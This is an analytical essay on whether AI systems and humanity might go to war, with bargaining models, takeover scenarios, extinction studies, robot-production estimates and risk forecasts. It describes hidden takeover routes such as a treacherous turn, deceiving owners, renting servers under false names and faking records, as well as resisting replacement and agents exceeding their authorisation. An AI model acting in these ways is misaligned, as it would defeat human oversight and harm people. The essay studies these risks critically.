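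In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell shows when those concessions are too small to prevent a war. Suppose that humanity and a group of AI systems divide a new pot worth 1 in each of two rounds, and that a war in the first round decides who gets both pots. War still destroys a fifth of the value at stake. Humanity's chance of winning a war is 0.9 in the first round but only 0.1 in the second.

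If humanity fights at once, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If it keeps the peace, the AI systems can give it the whole first pot, worth 1. By the second round they are strong enough to expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, and they will not accept less. Humanity can therefore get at most 0.28 in that round, and might get as little as 0.08, which is all it could then expect from a war.

| What humanity can expect over both rounds | Chance falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | Chance falls from 0.8 to 0.1 |
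|---|---|---|
| War in the first round | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| Peace, with the largest believable concession later | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Peace, with the smallest concession later | 1.08 | 1.08 |

In the first case, humanity does better by fighting, whatever the AI systems offer. Both sides would prefer a deal that left humanity 0.45 in the second round, because humanity would get 1.45 in all and the AI systems would get 0.55, much more than the 0.16 they could expect from an immediate war. But the AI systems would have no reason to honour the deal once they were strong, and humanity knows this in advance. In the second case, the best peace that humanity could believe in is worth exactly as much as war, so the outcome depends on how generous humanity expects the AI systems to be.

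Powell also considers a longer future in which the odds of winning shift once and both sides care about later rounds almost as much as the present one. The declining side prefers war if the shift in the odds, multiplied by (1 − *d*), is larger than *d*, the share of everything that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the declining side prefers to fight when its odds would otherwise drop by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no drop is large enough, because even a certain victory would leave the winner with too little. Humanity would therefore have less reason to attack early if it expected to lose a great deal even in a war it won.

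The speed of the shift also matters. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and humanity's chance of winning fell by 10 percentage points at a time, no single step would meet Powell's condition. Humanity could accept a slightly worse deal after each step and end up as weak as it would after a sudden shift, but without a war.

Goldstein fears that AI would produce large and sudden shifts. Developers can make systems more capable by using more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and AI that helps to design better AI could speed up the process. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these abrupt jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that finer measures showed steady improvement. But some important tasks in a war, such as breaking into a military network,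 are all-or-nothing, so a steadily improving system could still become able to do them suddenly.

The two sides could also disagree about things that determine who will be stronger later. In 1967 Israel took the Golan Heights from Syria. Whoever holds those hills has a military advantage, so neither country could give them up without becoming weaker in the next dispute. Goldstein thinks off-switches would raise the same problem. A system that lets people keep a working off-switch gives them a lasting advantage, but people who remove the switch lose their surest way of stopping the system. Letting a system improve itself a little would not work as a compromise either, because the system would be a little stronger in the next negotiation.

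Turning off an AI system is not an act of war today. Companies routinely retire old models and lose little by it. Trying to turn off AI systems would become dangerous once they were strong enough to resist but people still expected to win. A misaligned system might also be the side in decline, if its makers were about to replace it with a more capable model that did what they wanted. It would then have the same reason to act early that Sparta had.

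The model can explain why a war might happen, but not how likely one is. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute became a war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Goldstein gives reasons to think that peace between AI systems and humanity would be more fragile than peace between states, but does not establish how fragile.

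### Why a limited war might become total

Most wars have limits. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other in Korea but did not attack each other's territory. The economist Thomas Schelling explained such restraint with focal points, choices that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to pick them. For example, if two people are offered a prize for naming the same positive number without talking, they tend to say 1. In war, a focal point can be a river, a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and each side may observe that limit because it expects the other to do so.

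Goldstein illustrates this with a simple game. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best by matching the other, since 0.4 is better than 0.3 and 0.1 is better than nothing. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks its enemy is more likely than not to show restraint too.

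Goldstein thinks people and AI systems would have few focal points to help them trust each other. Armies have a reason to spare enemy civilians if the enemy could kill theirs in return, but if any AI system could join the fighting, there might be no AI civilians to spare. AI systems might also have no territory of their own, and some of their data centres would be in human cities, where people could not attack them without endangering other people. A ban on biological weapons would protect people but give AI systems nothing in return.

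The two sides might still want to protect some of the same things, such as chip factories and a power grid that serves both hospitals and data centres. Both could recognise that these should be off limits. This would work less well if the AI systems had backup copies and power supplies elsewhere, because they could then survive the loss of a grid that people could not live without.

### Goldstein's remedies

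Goldstein proposes remedies for each of these problems. Researchers could develop better tests of the abilities that matter in war, learn to interpret how AI systems reason, and run wargames. Developers could design systems to weigh evidence as people do. These steps would make disagreements about the odds less likely, but they would not make promises easier to keep. Better tests might even convince people that AI was about to overtake them and that they had to attack soon. Powell describes a similar case from the 1930s, when Britain was at first unsure what Hitler wanted and became readier to fight as it learned that no acceptable concession would satisfy him.

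To prevent sudden shifts in power, Goldstein would limit how fast AI systems can improve and stop them from improving one another. This addresses the problem most directly, but it requires competing companies and governments to hold back. If only some of them agreed, the others would have the most capable systems.

His proposals for creating focal points are less conventional. Developers could keep civilian AI systems clearly separate from military ones and give some systems physical bodies, so that similar weapons would threaten both sides. Governments could publish a price list that matched each human city with a group of computers, adapting an idea the physicist Leo Szilard had in 1955 for nuclear war. People could also give AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that any fighting would be over its borders.

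An AI territory might help to limit a war, but it would also give AI systems a base and a common cause. Other proposals of Goldstein's would instead divide them. He suggests building AI systems in many different ways, to make it harder for them to cooperate against people, and giving them rights within existing countries, so that they would identify with those countries. People would probably have to choose between keeping AI systems divided and making them a single party to negotiate with.

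He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, since democracies almost never fight each other. But that record comes from countries whose citizens cannot copy themselves. An AI system that could copy itself into a million voters overnight would make most voting rules unworkable, so people would need a way to decide what counts as one citizen.

### Would there be two sides?

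The bargaining model has only two parties, and Goldstein accepts that AI systems would have to act together to fight humanity. He suggests they might learn to do so by first striking against companies that used their labour, then pooling money for projects that benefited them all, and later setting up forces to protect one another. They might also organise through AI corporations that became rich enough to rival states. Even without a government of their own, groups of AI systems could fight as guerrillas or take part in a civil war, especially in a country with weak political institutions.

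AI systems might have no more reason to support each other than people do. Two copies of the same model could be rivals if one worked for a bank and the other for its competitor. Copies would be natural allies if their training had given them all the same unintended goal, such as getting as much computing power as possible for models of their own kind. Whether they cooperated would then depend on the exact goal, not simply on their all being AI.

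AI systems might instead fight one another. In a fictional scenario in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University in the United States, an American AGI takes control of the country's defences in May 2030, supposedly to stop a Chinese one. The Chinese AGI responds within 12 hours, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. People survive, but with seventeenth-century technology. Such a war would be catastrophic for people even though neither system was trying to harm them.

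Humanity would also be divided. Some governments and companies would gain from working with an AI system that others wanted to shut down, and might protect it. Any war would then probably have people and machines on both sides, and the AI systems' human allies could own property, sign contracts and give the systems access to weapons. The bargaining model would still apply to these alliances, but deals among many parties would be harder to reach and easier to break.

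### What if one side is far stronger?

Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human-level power. He accepts that a model of bargaining is not useful when one side is far stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill, because the stronger side can win with almost no losses.

Fearon's original version of the model can show what happens as that point approaches, because it lets each side lose a different amount by fighting. If A has a 99% chance of winning and fighting would lose it the equivalent of only 1% of the total, it will reject any share below 98%. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but humanity gets at most 2%.

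Whether people could live well on 2% depends on what the parties are dividing. Two percent of the whole solar system's resources might be plenty, but 2% of today's Earth would be a disaster, since farming alone takes up roughly a third of the land. So even a correct prediction of peace would be only partly reassuring.

Goldstein treats human-level power as a wide range, which would leave time for bargaining to matter, but the range could be narrow. A system that matches a skilled person can run as thousands of copies, work without sleep and perhaps help design its successor. If AI passes through this stage within months, the result may depend less on bargaining than on how a much stronger system treats people once it no longer needs a deal.

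### Could trade and legal rights keep the peace?

Goldstein's most developed remedy is to make peace more profitable. With Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, he proposes that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that corporations already have these rights. The proposal is meant to protect people and does not depend on AI being conscious or deserving rights.

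Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%. The first system has a reason to resist, because its replacement would not pursue the first system's goals. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models hid their aims or acted to avoid changes to their goals. Researchers designed those experiments to test whether models could behave this way, so the results are weak evidence of how often they would.

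The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. In the invented example below, the first number in each cell is humanity's payoff and the second is the AI systems'.

| | AI systems hold back | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humanity attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

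If the AI systems hold back, humanity gets a payoff of 5 by attacking and only 3 by holding back. If they attack, humanity gets 1 by fighting back and 0 by holding back. The AI systems face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein think threats of legal punishment would not change this, because an AI system that expects its owners to shut it down has little more to lose. A right not to be shut down would not help much either. People could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful, and the right would benefit the AI only by making its owners worse off.

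Trade between AI systems and people could make war less likely because both sides gain from it. People might provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, and each successful deal would make the next one more likely. The contracts would have to be small enough for a court to enforce. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But billions of ordinary deals could give each side more to gain from continued trade than from defeating the other.

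In the example, suppose future trade is worth another 4 to each side if neither attacks. Mutual restraint is then worth 7 to each, so a side that expects restraint no longer gains by attacking. A side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, because it gets 1 instead of nothing. Rights would therefore make peace possible but not guarantee it. With these numbers, a side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will.

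The proposal works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by buying a service from someone who is worse at it than you are. Suppose an AI system can use an hour of computing time either to do research worth $1,000 or to inspect ten power lines, while a person can inspect only one in that time. Inspecting a line costs the system $100 of research, so it gains by paying a person anything less than that to do it.

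This holds only while computing time is scarce. If the system could buy another hour for $5, it could inspect each line for 50 cents, and nobody could live on what it would pay for the work. People also need land and energy that an AI system might want for itself. Employers stopped using horses for most work once a horse cost more to keep than its work was worth, although there were still jobs a horse could do. Salib and Goldstein argue only that trade could remain worthwhile for longer than many expect. This seems right, but trade would no longer be a reason for peace if it eventually stopped being worthwhile.

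Critics can also point out that Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914 and still went to war. The political scientist Dale Copeland has argued that trade discourages war only while the parties expect the trade to continue. An AI system that expected to make everything it needed soon would not expect to keep trading, and people who understood this might want to strike before it became self-sufficient.

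The most serious objection is that property rights could cause the shift in power that Goldstein fears. An AI system could spend its earnings on more computing power, better successors, or human allies. Salib and Goldstein reply that this danger is smaller than it looks, because the gains from trade give the system a reason to keep the peace. They also argue that rights make punishment possible. A court can fine an AI system that owns property, and a legislature could forbid it to buy weapons or improve itself without permission, on penalty of losing its wealth.

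That would work while courts and police were stronger than the AI systems they had to control. People would also have to grant the rights early enough for trade to become valuable before a conflict began. At that stage people could still easily shut the systems down, and the companies that owned them would be giving up valuable property to prevent a war that many people did not expect.

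## Would an AI takeover need robots, or a war at all?

An AI system that expected to lose a war against humanity would have good reason not to start one. It could instead collect money and allies while behaving well, and act only when people could no longer stop it. Many researchers who warn of an AI takeover have something like this in mind, and robots play little part in it. Others think people might give up control without being attacked.

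In September 2026 researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI might destroy humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad ways this could happen: people could turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Losing control is harder to picture because software has no body. Data centres run on electricity that people generate and chips that people make, so an AI system that got rid of people would soon stop working unless something else could do their jobs.

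### Winning without an army

The best-known account of a takeover is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a system far better than any person at planning, persuasion, hacking, making money, inventing weapons and improving AI itself. While it was weak, the system would cooperate, because its makers would retrain or delete it if it caused trouble. It would turn against them only when they could no longer stop it, a moment Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". His idea is hard to test because a system waiting to turn would behave like a harmless one, and researchers could tell them apart only by finding the plan in the system's internal workings.

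Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes its maker's control, steals money and gets people to work for it. It then spreads an engineered disease that leaves humanity short of workers and more reliant on AI and robots. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what a real system would do. They compare the situation to a chess game against a far stronger player, in which you can be sure you will lose even though you can't predict the moves.

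Chess players start with the same pieces, but an AI system would start with whatever computers, money and permissions people had given it. A grandmaster with only a king will lose to a beginner with a full set. Much of the disagreement about takeover is about how quickly great intelligence could make up for having so few resources.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no cleverer than people could win by outnumbering them. He assumes that training the first system able to do any remote job takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6%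 of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on each one.

The result depends on the ratio of two very uncertain numbers. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would be three million copies. That is more workers than any company has, but far too few to rival humanity until their number had grown a great deal.

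Karnofsky also suggests that the copies could make money by trading on financial markets or selling inventions, then use payment, deception or blackmail to get people to rent buildings and servers for them. The property would be in a person's name, so the authorities would have little reason to look inside. Alternatively, the copies could find security holes in their own company's servers and fake the records to hide that they were working for themselves. From a few such bases, they could design weapons, break into other computers and arrange for factories to build robots with hidden controls. They would avoid open conflict until they expected to win.

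Karnofsky accepts that people could make a takeover harder by unplugging the servers, and that they could destroy most of the copies by attacking a few large data centres if they discovered the plan early. The copies would therefore have to stay hidden when they were weakest. A landlord might wonder about the electricity bill, a bank might freeze an account, and any of the hired people might talk. But criminal groups have run businesses behind false names for years, and most of the hired people would not need to know who was employing them.

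Companies could also use other AI systems to look for suspicious activity. Karnofsky's scenario assumes that AI systems around the world, including those people use for protection, cooperate against people. He states this assumption openly, because he wants to show only that such an alliance could win, not that it would form. But his argument depends heavily on it, because the number of copies would matter much less if copies with rival owners reported each other.

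Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a useful way to judge stories like these. They break a disaster into steps, such as the first failure, its spread and people's failure to intervene, and ask for separate evidence for each. Evidence that a system can find security holes supports one step of Karnofsky's scenario, but it does very little to show that the system could run a secret headquarters for years.

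### Giving up control a little at a time

People could also lose control without any hidden plan. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas survive only if people pass them on. If AI systems took over more of these roles, institutions could gradually serve people less, even if every AI system did what its user asked.

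Changes in one area could then speed up changes in another. Firms that replaced their staff with AI could spend some of the savings on lobbying against rules that protect human jobs. Politicians would have less reason to resist if most tax revenue came from those firms, and AI systems that wrote most of the news might make the arrangement seem normal. In the end, people could no longer command resources or influence events in any meaningful way.

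*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who controls his fields well but cannot cook still goes hungry after a good harvest. By this definition, people can lose control simply because AI disrupts something they rely on, such as the food supply, even if no AI system gains control. The definition is much broader than the usual one, which concerns people's ability to constrain the AI itself, and it covers some very ordinary failures. Chin and colleagues accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time.

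Handing work over to an AI system could become irreversible even if people never agreed to give up control. Suppose a country's electricity grid has 500 engineers, and its operator lets an AI system decide which power stations should run. In the first year, the engineers could take back the job in an afternoon. After 15 years, most of them have retired and nobody has trained replacements. The AI system has meanwhile redesigned the grid around millions of small batteries that it adjusts every second, which no human team could do. People can still switch off the system, but the country would lose power for months while they built a simpler grid.

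A yearly drill in which engineers ran the grid without AI would show how dependent the country had become and help the engineers keep some of their skills. It would also cost money and make the grid less efficient for a few days, so companies or countries that skipped such drills would have an advantage over competitors that held them. Binder (2026) argues similarly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if one American state banned robot workers, factories would move to another, and if every state banned them, China could end up with a much larger industrial base.

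Binder also compares a fully automated country to one that lives on oil. Rulers who get their money from oil rather than taxes can ignore the public, and often do. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that countries that already have strong institutions before they automate could keep them if they decided early who would own the machines and how the public would share the income.

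Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment. People may hand over much of their work and still be able to replace the system, overrule it or change the law. An existential disaster would require them to permanently lose every realistic way of doing so, which is a demanding condition that nobody has shown is likely to be met. However, the gradual route is in one respect a more plausible forecast than the secret plot, because its early stages require only that companies buy software that saves them money.

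### Who would repair the power stations?

Suppose an AI system somehow killed nearly everyone tomorrow. Coal and gas power stations would run out of fuel or shut themselves down, and the grid would fail with them. Large data centres have diesel generators, but usually only enough fuel for a few days. A dam or a solar farm might power some computers for longer, until a pump or a transformer broke and nobody was there to fix it. Replacing the chips would be harder still. The most advanced chip factories use lithography machines with more than 100,000 parts, which come from suppliers in many countries, who rely on suppliers of their own. An AI system with any long-term goal would have killed the people it depended on to keep running.

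In 2025, researchers at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction despite such obstacles. They assumed that a hostile AI existed and asked only whether it could succeed. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarises the findings in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

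| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and too spread out for the world's 12,000 or so warheads |
| Engineered diseases | Possibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Very strong greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle | Someone would have to make a few hundred million tonnes without being stopped |

The study set a very high bar for extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Even a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Either would be among the worst events in history and could kill billions without counting as extinction.

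The routes would also be more dangerous together. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report as saying that a disease might not need to be more than 99% lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. The much smaller population left would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

According to Vermeer's team, an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction by any route. It would have to intend extinction, because none of these plans could succeed by accident. It would need control of physical systems, such as chemical plants or missile launchers. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough. And it would have to keep running after society collapsed, to find and kill the survivors. The team concluded that a system lacking any one of the four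 would fail, but thought that someone could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

The need to keep running is a serious obstacle for present systems. According to The Sociable, the team thinks the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once a disease had killed enough people. A system whose goals did not include its own survival could still cause a catastrophe, but it would probably stop working before it could kill the survivors.

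The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the researchers had considered only three weapons, although a system much cleverer than they are might find others. The objection is correct, but it would apply to any study. One commenter on the post reasonably asked for an example of a better method.

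The Observatory's other, more important objection is that an AI system does not have to kill everyone to take power. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the Germans bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI system was in charge, it could cause extinction by any method and at any speed it liked.

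The comparison makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch had already lost more than 2,000 soldiers in several days of fighting, and they surrendered to a large army in their country. An AI system without robots would have no such army. It might instead threaten things people depend on, and RAND has considered a scenario in which AI controls water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. But an AI system that cut off the electricity might lose its own power supply too.

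The Dutch railway strike later in the war is more instructive. In September 1944 about 30,000 railway workers stopped work to help the Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run the trains they needed, and they punished the strike by blocking food shipments to the west of the country, where a famine killed around 20,000 people that winter. The strikers had much less power than they had hoped because the Germans could replace them.

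An AI system that depended on human workers could still rule them, as occupiers and slave owners have done. But it would have to keep most of them alive, and the people who repaired its power lines could also cut those lines. If robots could do the repairs, people would lose both protections.

### How fast could robots replace people?

The world does not yet make many robots that could replace a worker, so an AI system would have few to acquire. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work. Factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms, which are strong and precise but mostly bolted to the floor, and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

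Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months. If this continued, factories would make around 75 million in 2031, but Denain and Rivière doubt that it will, because rapid growth is easy when output is tiny. They also looked at what would run out first. A humanoid needs gearboxes called reducers to turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a limb. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, so even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year.

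Manufacturers could expand the supply of reducers, which are much easier to make than computer chips. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027, so that money is no longer a limit. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 10 million a year, it would take a century to make a billion robots, even if none wore out.

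These estimates assume that people run the factories. Production could become much faster once robots did the work, because each new robot could help make the next. In their 2025 article *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect this to begin with AI systems directing human workers and making them much more productive. Robots would then replace the workers, and eventually much smaller machines, built by nanotechnology, could reproduce faster than ordinary factories can.

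An example with invented numbers shows why replacing the workers matters so much. Suppose a group of factories, with the mines and power stations that supply them, is worth 100 and produces 80 a year, of which 10 replaces worn-out equipment. If the owners reinvest the other 70, the group grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If people instead consume four-fifths of the output, as Binder says they do today, only 16 is left, or 6 after replacements, so the group grows by 6% a year and takes about 12 years to double.

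Companies today have little reason to build many more factories, because they could not find enough workers for them. Robots would remove that limit. Using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder estimates that a fully automated economy with the same production methods could double its output about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small part of total output.

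The table applies Binder's doubling times to an economy that starts with a million capable robots. Ten doublings bring the number of robots to just over a billion.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to reach a billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all output goes into growth | 1 year | 10 years |
| Half of output goes into growth | 20 months | Nearly 17 years |
| No fossil fuels | About 2 years | About 20 years |

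Growth would look slow for most of that time. With one doubling a year, there would be 32 million robots after five years, about 3% of the final number. Half of the billion would be built in the last year. A government that waited for robots to become common before deciding how to control them might have little time left.

The first million robots would also take a while. Binder expects the economy to need several years to double after AGI arrives, because factories would compete for the same machine tools and builders, and doubling electricity generation alone would take about four years. His calculation assumes AI that can already do any job a person can do from a computer. He argues that such a system could also control robots, and that each robot would soon pay for itself. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous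 work. Even at half a person's speed, and with half its time spent being repaired or charged, it would take less than six months.

Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that robots will be able to do such work soon. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are trying to teach robots manual skills mainly by showing them videos of people at work, which do not record what those people feel. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, which help people handle a screw or a cable without looking at it. Engineers have no good way to collect or use comparable touch data.

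Binder replies that simple hands can do a lot. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split metal hook that has no sense of touch, and workers have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. Factories could also redesign their processes so that robots would not need fingers. Denain and Rivière mention Physical Intelligence, a company whose robots do precise work with basic grippers.

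This reply is strong for new factories but weaker for repairs. Engineers can design an assembly line to suit a robot, but they cannot redesign every pipe and cable already in the ground, and things break in ways nobody planned for. The remote-controlled arms are also an imperfect comparison, because early versions were mechanical and passed some of the force back to the operator's hand. Brooks's argument is limited too, since he is criticising present training methods and timetables, and better sensors could overcome his objection.

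His doubts matter more for a takeover than for economic growth. Binder points out that if people had to do one task in 20, the economy could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone could move to the remaining jobs. But an AI system trying to get rid of people would still need them if their tasks included repairing transformers, no matter how many robots it had for everything else.

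The AI system might not have to build the robots itself. RAND warns that if robots become common, millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Their owners would already have bought and installed them in factories, power stations and homes, so an attacker would only need to break into the system that sends out updates. RAND also says that robots will probably do more good than harm in most settings, and that ordinary security measures could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly. For instance, a robot that accepts updates only after a person has checked and approved them would be harder to turn against its owner.

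### AI agents in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. Later that year, developers disclosed that some of their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, had taken actions on real computer systems that they were not authorised to take. RAND expects AI misbehaviour, from small mistakes to incidents that cause physical damage, to become a permanent risk for companies and governments.

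The disclosures do not necessarily contradict the February report, because people use "loss of control" for very different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, divide such events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. A *bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and has the most severe outcomes possible, such as human extinction.

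The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 are best classed as deviations, since people found the agents and stopped them. The February report focused mainly on a worse case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. But the incidents showed that an agent can cross a boundary on a real network, not only in a laboratory test, before the people responsible for it notice, which makes one early step of Karnofsky's scenario more believable.

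The incidents are much weaker evidence that the agents wanted power. An agent may break a rule because doing so helps it finish its task, and then have no further use for the access it gained. Karnofsky predicted scattered incidents in which AI systems tried to steal, lie or exploit security holes, and expected people to keep using AI anyway. Someone who thinks the agents are just unreliable software would have predicted much the same, so the incidents do little to settle who is right.

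The incidents also did not bring AI any closer to doing without people, because the agents ran on computers that people powered and repaired. The scale proposed by Stix and colleagues would miss a gradual takeover, because they left human disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain. For example, if a company gives an agent control of its accounts and then dismisses its accountants, there is no incident to report.

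The evidence for a hidden takeover would be much stronger if an agent secretly paid for its own servers, hired people under a false name and started working again after its developer thought it had been shut down. Evidence for the gradual route would be a power grid or a tax office that fails a drill because nobody there can run it without AI.

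## How likely are these outcomes, and how can a near risk be compared with a distant one?

In late 2025, a panel of experts estimated a 21% chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks will cause a catastrophe by 2030. In 2022, another group of experts estimated a 3% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. These estimates are not directly comparable because they cover different events over different periods, and the 21% figure is not the chance of a robot war.

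### What the 21% measures

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 people who work on AI risk, from 37 countries, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk but estimated severity only for those they said they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

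They did this for two futures, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for three of the risks.

| Kind of risk | Carrying on as now (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
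| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, copy themselves, deceive people or hack, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. The intervals describe how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. The true chance could easily lie outside them.

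Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". An event would count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like privacy or democracy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. A cyberattack that cost as much would fall in the same category as a war that killed more than a million people, even if the cyberattack killed no one.

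The category is also very broad. It includes malicious software and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons developed with the help of AI, as well as autonomous weapons. The experts gave a single figure for all of these, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% they would assign to armed robots. The surveys and tournaments described below don't give a separate figure for autonomous weapons either.

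The catastrophic level seems to have been easy to reach. Even with pragmatic efforts, the experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content such as hate speech, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Hate speech written by AI seems unlikely to kill a million people by 2030, but the scale also counted a global breakdown of truth and trust as catastrophic. People who have to divide points among several outcomes also tend to give each one a few, which raises the figures for unlikely outcomes.

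Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other reasons for caution. Many of the experts may have joined the panel because they were already worried, and they rated the subjects they worked on. The risks also overlap, so adding 21.5%, 21.0% and 18.0% does not give the chance that at least one of the three happens.

A forecast of robot war would need a narrower question, such as whether weapons that choose their own targets will kill more than 10,000 people in any one year before 2031. Forecasters would have very little evidence to use, because few deaths from these weapons have been confirmed so far.

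### Why other forecasts are so much lower

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the likelihood of much larger disasters. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate at predicting events a year or two ahead. Participants discussed the questions in teams and could win money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted the others' answers.

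The table gives the median answers that Hadshar reported in a post written with the institute. A catastrophe here means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
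| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

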